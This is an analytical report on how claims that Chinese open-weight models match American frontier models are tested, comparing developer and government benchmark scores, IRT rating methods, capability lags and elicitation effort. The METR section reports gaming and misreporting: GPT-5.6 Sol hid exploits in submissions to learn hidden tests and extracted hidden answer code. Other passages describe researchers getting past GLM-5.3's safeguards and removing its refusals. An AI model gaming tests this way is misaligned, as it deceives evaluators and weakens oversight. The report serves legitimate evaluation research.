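The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), took these scores to mean that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. CAISI combined the results of its own tests in a statistical model and found that V4 Pro was closest in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

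The table gives the scores, in percent, from both sides. A dash means that the tester did not report the test.

| Test | V4 Pro, developer's figure | Opus 4.6, developer's figure | V4 Pro, government's figure | Opus 4.6, government's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 90.1 | 91.3 | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing public software) | 80.6 | 80.8 | 74 | 79 |
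| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 67.9 | 65.4 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 55.4 | 57.3 | – | – |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and PhD-level science) | – | – | 74 | 72 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | – | – | 97 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | – | – | 46 | 63 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | – | – | 44 | 60 |
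| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | – | – | 32 | 46 |

DeepSeek's and CAISI's results hardly contradict each other, because only the first two tests appear in both sets. They agree on GPQA Diamond, which CAISI repeated to check that it had set the model up correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored about seven points lower in CAISI's testing than in DeepSeek's, and Opus 4.6 scored about two points lower. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token budget.

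The disagreement comes from the last three rows, where V4 Pro trails by 14 to 17 points. The hacking score is the weakest evidence of the three because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest. But the other two gaps are just as large.

DeepSeek described V4 Pro more modestly than its table of scores suggests. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best. On a private test of 30 coding tasks taken from the work of DeepSeek's engineers, V4 Pro passed 67 percent, against 70 percent for Opus 4.5, a model about half a year old. So V4 Pro was closest to an older model on DeepSeek's private test too. The claim of parity with two-month-old models is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's public scores, and DeepSeek did not quite make that claim itself.

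DeepSeek has since released a newer version. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as 60.0 with tools allowed. The April preview scored 48.2. CAISI's May result applies only to the preview, so a claim for or against parity today would need a new test.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. In its announcement, *GLM-5.2*, the company put the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. It reported a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 85.0 for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* gives Z.ai's result on FrontierSWE, a set of engineering projects that take from hours to dozens of hours. GLM-5.2 scored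 74.4 percent, one point behind Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, look quite different:

| Test run by the government | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
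| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits for browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on FrontierSWE, but GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench. Chance does not explain the 19-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on PortBench. Their standard errors are 4.5 and 4.0 points, so the 90 percent interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 29 points. A tester with a 10-point equivalence margin could not call the two models equivalent, and an ordinary significance test would find them different.

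CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was released in February and is older than either model Z.ai named. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. It considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in cybersecurity.

Z.ai made a claim about coding and published no results on cyber tests, so a developer with a threshold for cyberattacks could not have learned from the claim whether GLM-5.2 had crossed it. The assessment shows that coding and hacking ability can diverge. A developer that dismissed GLM-5.2 because Z.ai's coding claim had failed on PortBench would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

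### Why the two sets of scores differ

Part of the difference comes from which tests each side chose. DeepSeek reported 22 tests for V4 Pro, but none covered cybersecurity or ARC-AGI-style puzzles, two of the areas where the model was furthest behind. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a company will naturally report the tests its customers know and its engineers have worked on.

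Some tests are also too easy to separate the models. In CAISI's May results, every model scored between 92 and 100 percent on two of the three mathematics tests, and between 90 and 100 on the third.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a more serious problem. A developer that collects training text from the internet may include public tests by accident. Tuning to public tests is subtler. A developer can train a model on many tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark without including any of its questions. The model's score then rises more than its ability to do other work.

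Held-out benchmarks guard against both, because a developer cannot train on or imitate tasks it has never seen. CAISI built one such benchmark, PortBench, and has not published its tasks. It describes PortBench as uncontaminated. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set offers weaker protection because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, may have exposed its puzzles to a few outside parties.

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. Contamination or tuning would produce this pattern, but CAISI did not examine the model's training data. PortBench may also require a skill that V4 Pro lacks, since porting a whole program is a different task from repairing a fault in one.

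The American models' scores also make it harder to blame contamination or tuning by the Chinese developers alone. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score in CAISI's tests rose from 79 to 87.1 on SWE-bench Verified but only from 60 to 60.7 on PortBench. Either American models also gain more on public tests than on unfamiliar work, or PortBench measures an ability that improves separately from other abilities.

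The Chinese models also fall behind on public tests. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both trailed on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as public. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in November 2025, with GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 91.8 for GPT-5 and 82.2 for Opus 4, and it also beat Opus 4 on GPQA.

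On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0, against 73.5 for GPT-5 and 46.9 for Opus 4. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 56.2, against 63.0 for GPT-5 and 66.7 for Opus 4. CAISI called it the most capable model from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Models that came close on exam questions again fell behind on tasks that require many steps with tools, and here the software and cyber tests were public. Contamination can widen or narrow such a gap, but a gap can appear without it.

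### What distillation might explain

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. American companies and the White House accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale without permission. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Unlike contamination, distillation can pass on real ability. A model trained on Claude's answers, for example, can learn to write good code. But distillation may pass on ability unevenly, so parity claims based on strong general scores could lead people to overestimate the model in areas where the original model refused to answer.

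*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, in The Decoder, applied this idea to Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few answers to such requests. That could explain why Kimi K3 did well on standard tests but badly on exploit writing.

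This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the pattern of scores. Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart measured how much distillation contributed to any model's results. GLM-5.2 also fits the theory poorly if Z.ai distilled in the same way, because CAISI found that its cyber ability matched a newer model than its overall ability did. To show that a rival's high scores overstated its model's ability, a developer would need to test that ability, because an accusation of distillation would not be enough.

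### Who gains from a small gap or a large one

A challenger that appears level with the leader gains customers, partly because people then compare its prices with the leader's. Michael Horowitz, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), called V4 at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that it had found similarly capable. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, but its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

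Developers trying to attract investors also have a strong incentive to look close to the frontier. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, which had reached about $65 billion by mid-July, though its coding claim may have had little to do with the rise. CAISI notes that the company planned another listing in Shanghai to raise more capital.

Market analysts can make the gap look small on their own. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that, according to the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding. In October, the same firm put the gap at 3 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares DeepSeek's 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on LiveBench, a public test of general question answering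 and reasoning. It doesn't show how close the Chinese models are in cybersecurity or unfamiliar programming work.

A leading developer wants to look far ahead to attract customers, but a competitor clause may give it more freedom if a rival looks close. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point about countries, saying that America's lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

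Qian argues that talk of China catching up has persisted even though evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models to be behind. Under a competitor clause, a leading developer might accept a rival's overly favorable claims about itself, because they help the rival convince customers that it has caught up and give the leader permission to proceed. Neither developer has much reason to look for a test that the rival would fail.

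A government may want its own industry to appear to be ahead. In 2025 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, issued its first DeepSeek evaluation with a press release promising that the Commerce Department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". A large gap also supports the case for American controls on chip exports. In the same Council on Foreign Relations article, Chris McGuire took V4's lag as a sign that the controls were working, while Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst took a narrowing gap as a reason to doubt them. But an official who wanted tighter controls could also use a small gap to raise the alarm, so a government does not always have an interest in showing a large one.

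Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Examples are DeepSeek's admission that it trailed the frontier by three to six months and CAISI's finding that a Chinese model had probably become the best open-weight model in the world.

### The dispute over tests that outsiders cannot run

CAISI says it committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them for their results. A tester free to choose among thirty benchmarks could make almost any two models look equal or far apart. The commitment protects the overall score from such selection, but one of CAISI's charts shows only tests on which V4 Pro lagged, and the tests where it was level appear only in the full table. CAISI also changed the suite between its May and July evaluations, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench.

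Critics doubt the tests themselves. A Hacker News commenter, ollin, offered two readings of the V4 Pro results. One was that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks. The other, which the commenter called less charitable, was that the US government had found US models best on benchmarks that only the US government could run. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese government test had reached the opposite conclusion. The second reading could be right without any ill will, because a tester who fixes faults that hold back familiar models but overlooks those that hold back unfamiliar ones will tilt the results.

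The commenter counted CTF-Archive-Diamond among the private tests, but CAISI has since described it as public. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a foundation outside government. CAISI's results do not uniformly favour American models, since V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and OTIS-AIME. Epoch AI, a research organisation outside government, also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023.

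The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 answers more of the objection. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute joined the American testers, and they used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

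Even so, outsiders could repeat only half of that comparison. Anyone with Kimi K3's weights and enough computing power can run ExploitBench on it. But UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. An independent tester using the public versions would probably find a smaller gap, because those versions may refuse to write exploits. UK AISI belongs to a second government, but Britain also has some stake in how America's industry compares with China's.

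PortBench remains the hardest to check. If CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them, and the test would no longer show how models handle unfamiliar problems. In May, CAISI said it planned to release a detailed description, which would help critics look for bias in the design but not for faults in the runs. It could also let a tester with no stake in the result run PortBench under a confidentiality agreement, or publish old tasks after replacing them. Until then, the PortBench scores are good reason to doubt a claim of parity in coding, but a developer that disputes the scores cannot find out where its model went wrong.

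## Can scores from different test suites be put on one scale?

Testers can combine scores from different suites into one number per model if enough models have taken the same tests. CAISI did this when it concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed like a model eight months older. Epoch AI uses a different formula and many more scores. Both methods rest on assumptions that can fail, and a developer should check those assumptions before treating two models with similar numbers as equally dangerous.

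### How CAISI turns results into one number

CAISI's method is based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists use to mark exams. IRT places test takers and questions on a single continuum that nobody can observe directly, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θi, task j has a difficulty δj, and the chance that the model solves the task is

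p = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI starts from a table of which model solved which task and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit the table best. It has to estimate both together, because whether a model solves a task depends on both the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

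The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that model i solves task j are e^(θi − δj). If we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the odds of any two models differ by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale like Elo, the chess rating system, on which a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds. Multiplying θ by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts it to this scale.

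In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had 999, and V4 Pro had 800. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro correspond to a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1, so V4 Pro's odds are 1/14 and its chance of success is about 7 percent. The same sum for other tasks gives:

| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task | Chance for Opus 4.6 | Chance for V4 Pro |
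|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 7% |
| 90% | 67% | 39% |
| 99% | 96% | 88% |

CAISI gives a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 28 points for both GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the models is 460 points, plus or minus 40, and the factor is between about 11 and 18. These ranges account for chance variation in the results, but not for the possibility that the formula describes the models badly.

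### Where the assumptions are weak

CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability for all tasks, which implies that a model with a higher rating has a better chance on every task in every field. CAISI's own results show that this is only roughly true. In July, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent, a gap of more than ten standard errors. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 led by 70.5 percent to 65.6 percent, though that difference could be chance. Both are cyber tests, so a single rating does not fully describe a model's ability even within one field.

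For the July report, CAISI fitted two statistical models, one to all its tests and one to the cyber tests alone. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2 overall, but in cyber it scored level with Opus 4.6, which is two months newer than GPT-5.2. The overall score is the wrong one to use for a threshold about cyberattacks.

The formula also assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model, and CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts well. Apart from the weights, a model's rating therefore depends only on how many tasks it solves, not which ones. If two models take the same 100 tasks and each solves 60, they get the same rating, even if one solved the ten hardest and failed ten easy ones. This matters more for a parity claim than for an ordinary ranking, because a threshold for dangerous ability is mostly about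 the hardest tasks.

The 14-fold factor applies to single tasks and shrinks when testers add tasks up. Suppose that both models always solve half the tasks in a test, and that on the other half GPT-5.5 succeeds 50 percent of the time and V4 Pro 7 percent. Their totals are 75 and about 53 percent, and the odds calculated from those totals differ by a factor of only 2.6. The totals that CAISI published in May show factors of this size:

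| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Factor between the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |

The factors vary either because some tests contain more tasks that are very easy or very hard for both models, or because V4 Pro really is closer to GPT-5.5 in science than in hacking. The results for each task could distinguish these explanations, but the totals are not enough.

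Models also need to share tasks for their ratings to be comparable. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models in May, but it ran V4 Pro on only nine benchmarks. The July ratings also use older tests such as Cybench and MMLU Pro. If an old model was tested only on old benchmarks and a new model only on new ones, the estimated gap between them depends on models tested on both, and errors in those comparisons add up. CAISI is better placed than most testers to make these comparisons because it runs the tests itself, with the same software around each model and the same token budgets.

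CAISI sometimes filled in missing results. For example, it used IRT to predict the part of V4 Pro's CTF-Archive-Diamond score that it had not measured. This is a reasonable way to save money if the IRT formula holds. But the prediction adds no information beyond the challenges that V4 Pro attempted, and it can't be evidence for the formula used to make it.

CAISI weights its five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. If the weights apply to the nine tests that V4 Pro took, the single set of abstract puzzles counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro did badly on the puzzles and well in mathematics, so a tester who weighted every question equally would have got a different gap. Equal weighting is a fair default for a general index, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model helps people attack computer networks.

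The mathematics tests add little to the ratings because every model scored 90 percent or more on them. In the one-parameter model, a task adds p(1 − p) to the precision of an AI model's rating, where p is the AI model's chance of solving it. A task with a 50 percent chance adds 0.25, more than eight times the 0.03 added by a task with a 97 percent chance. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the same point, that a benchmark is sensitive mainly to abilities close to its difficulty.

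When scores are near the maximum, small details of the set-up can also affect them more than differences between models do. In July, CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that mainly told the model how to format its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, a bigger change than most gaps between the leading models on these tests.

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is σ(αb(Cm − Db)), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Unlike CAISI's formula, it includes a slope α that lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others, and it predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because results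 for single questions are often unavailable.

Averaging lets Epoch include many more models and tests, but splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect make the index count it twice, even though the questions were the same. CAISI's weights have a milder version of this problem, since an extra mathematics test reduces the weight of the other mathematics tests but not of the other domains.

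Epoch's data also come from many testers. Some scores came from Epoch's own runs and others from outside sources, which did not always use the same software for different models. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five combinations of model and benchmark had no score. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to make sure that the remaining models had benchmarks in common. CAISI tests fewer models and has more control over the testing, but outsiders cannot run all of its tests, whereas Epoch publishes its code.

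Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture a model's capabilities. They found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A related analysis of nearly the same data found that two factors explain most of the variation in scores: general capability, and a second factor its author called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with different strengths can therefore have the same index value. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that translate it into an expected score on each benchmark.

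### One model, several lags

A capability lag is the number of months between a model's release and the earlier release of a frontier model with similar performance. The lag depends on which test is used to compare the models, even though it sounds more concrete than a rating. The table gives lags for V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, released in June.

| Measure | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
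| Developer's own scores | about 2, as CAISI reads them | 2 or less, for coding |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | – | 3.4 |
| CAISI, all domains | 8 | 6 |
| CAISI, cyber only | – | 4 |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated company network | more than 7 | just under 7 |

The third and fourth figures for GLM-5.2 come from the same tester in the same report. The British results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers short tasks that each need one skill and long attacks on simulated networks. On the network in the table, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability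 to carry out a long plan.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind record-holding models by an average of four months since January. It had not given V4 Pro an ECI score at that point. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent record-holding model that was not significantly better. To judge significance, it refitted the index many times on resampled scores, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of the refits.

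This rule favors the open model when the comparison is uncertain. Noisier scores make it harder to show that the older model is better, so they shorten the measured lag. A parity claim based on "no significant difference" has the same weakness. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimate, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The same index also supports longer estimates of the gap. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. It reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress. Epoch also compared the gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A company citing Epoch could therefore put the gap at four months or at more than eight without misquoting a number. Epoch adds that its figure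 may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers don't always release their best models.

Grouping the models by country instead of by openness changes the answer again. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. In cybersecurity, the safety research firm Lyptus Research estimates that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months and that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Together, these estimates imply that the best open models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

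Even the lag between two models reaching the same score is open to dispute. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of a score that OpenAI's o1-preview reached in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached 4.3 months later. That lag could be assigned to either the start or the end of the period. The first model to pass a given score is also more likely than others to have been lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky and can make the lag look longer than it is.

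### Why a lag does not locate a threshold

A lag is the distance between two models, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a rival has crossed a fixed capability threshold without knowing when the frontier crossed it. The rating scales don't contain that information. Even their zero points are arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty in CAISI's formula wouldn't change any prediction. A tester could mark a threshold on the scale only by including tasks that closely match the threshold's description and seeing which models solve them.

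A model's lag can be misleading, as GLM-5.2's results show. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex on its short cyber tasks, but on the simulated network GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. The simulated network is closer to the threshold's wording about automating whole attacks, so matching GPT-5.3-Codex on the short tasks does not establish that GLM-5.2 is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution.

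Progress is also uneven, so the same lag can mean a small or a large difference in ability. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its results up to February did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. If open-weight models take four months to match an ordinary release, they may take much longer to match a breakthrough, or may match it quickly once their developers know it is possible.

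A model that lags by only a few months can also score well below the best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of hard public benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, illustrates the opposite error. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of Epoch's index made only from cyber tests. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September 2026, so if Epoch counted back from its release, the model matched the frontier of March or earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. A developer might conclude that GLM-5.3 could not do what had made Mythos Preview alarming.

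Anthropic reached a different conclusion by testing for that ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model to do so. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger of a rival with weak safeguards. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch's researchers also got working one-click exploits out of GLM-5.3, for six releases of Firefox and at roughly $1,000 each. These results show that a model can gain a dangerous ability while its average score still lags. They don't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, and its average score suggests that it doesn't.

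### How a scoring rule can move a result

Two testers can agree on the tasks, the model and the statistics and still disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's method resembles IRT, except that it uses human working time as the measure of difficulty.

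Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

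| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure is fair if Sol cheated because it couldn't do the task, but it understates the model if Sol took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set contains over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, so the two larger figures far exceed the length of any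 task in it.

The choice of rule could decide a parity claim. Transformer points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. A rival whose model had an 11-hour horizon could then claim to match Sol, but at 270 hours, Sol would be about 24 times ahead of that model. Ho and colleagues estimate that time horizons double roughly every five months. The lowest and highest figures come from the same runs treated differently, but at that rate the gap between them equals almost two years of progress.

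METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also did not believe that Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR thinks that the prompts in a tester's software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers who both count cheating as failure could still get different horizons for the same model.

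How testers should treat cheating depends on the threshold. If the threshold concerns automated research, a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the research. If it concerns cyberattacks, breaking into the test's hidden files is itself a small cyberattack, and a tester who records it only as a failure discards evidence of the ability the threshold describes.

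## How much does the result depend on the testers' effort?

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers worked to draw out its ability. They choose the prompt and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. They also set the token budget, the amount of text the model may process and produce in one attempt. Someone with more time or skill can get more out of the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user could draw out.

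For a parity claim, how much testers underestimate the models matters less than whether they underestimate both by the same amount. If they miss ten points of each model's ability, the comparison is still about right, but if they miss two points of one model's ability and fifteen of the other's, a clear lead can look like a tie.

### Why the gap differs between a developer's model and a rival's

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else. It has versions that refuse less, engineers who know where the model tends to go wrong, and a scaffold the model may have been trained with. When its engineers test a rival's closed model, they have to use the public interface. The rival's classifiers may block some requests, and the engineers can't tell how the model would have done without those blocks. They may also run it in a scaffold built for their own model and leave its settings at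 the defaults. All of this makes the rival's model look weaker than it is.

Testers face fewer of these handicaps with an open-weight model. They can run it on their own servers, where no classifier screens their requests, and they can change the model itself. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers created a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals that could still do most normal tasks. The change was hardly necessary, because Fasano and colleagues got past the original model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests with simple techniques. Those techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An outsider who compared GLM-5.3 with the public version of a closed American model would see nearly all of GLM-5.3's ability but only part of the American model's.

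So the direction of the bias depends on who is testing and what access they have:

| Testers | What they can do | Model likely to look too weak |
|---|---|---|
| A developer comparing its model with a rival's closed model | Remove refusals and tune the scaffold for its own model; use only the public interface for the rival's | The rival's |
| An outsider comparing a public closed model with an open-weight one | Work around the closed model's safeguards at best; modify the open-weight model freely | The closed model |
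| A government institute with special access | Have the closed model's outer safeguards switched off; run the open-weight model as released | The open-weight model, if nobody tunes the set-up for it |

Testers' motives also affect their effort. Anthropic wanted to know whether GLM-5.3 was dangerous and had commercial and political reasons to find that it was, so it tested the model thoroughly. Kumari reports that Anthropic used automated benchmarks and sessions in which human researchers worked with the model. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56.

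That is 12.2 percent against 13.7 percent. If all the attempts were independent, the 90 percent interval for the gap would run from about −2 to +5 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the attempts covered only 41 flaws, apparently with ten attempts at each. A 10-point equivalence margin is far too generous here because it is almost as large as the scores, so the −2 to +5 interval fitting well inside it is weak evidence that the models are equivalent. Even so, GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview on this test than Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would suggest.

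### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro

AISI's July 2026 study of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro is the clearest public example of a comparison with equal budgets. AISI picked each model because it was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

It gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. A technical person with little cybersecurity experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 called for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5.

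The models then attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled.

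AISI says that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it did not try to tune anything for them. It did not measure by how much, so "slightly" is its judgment. Some of its results support that judgment:

- AISI also ran the full set of 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. A tight budget therefore doesn't explain where they ranked on short tasks.
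- Refusals hardly got in the way. V4 Pro sometimes declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past this.

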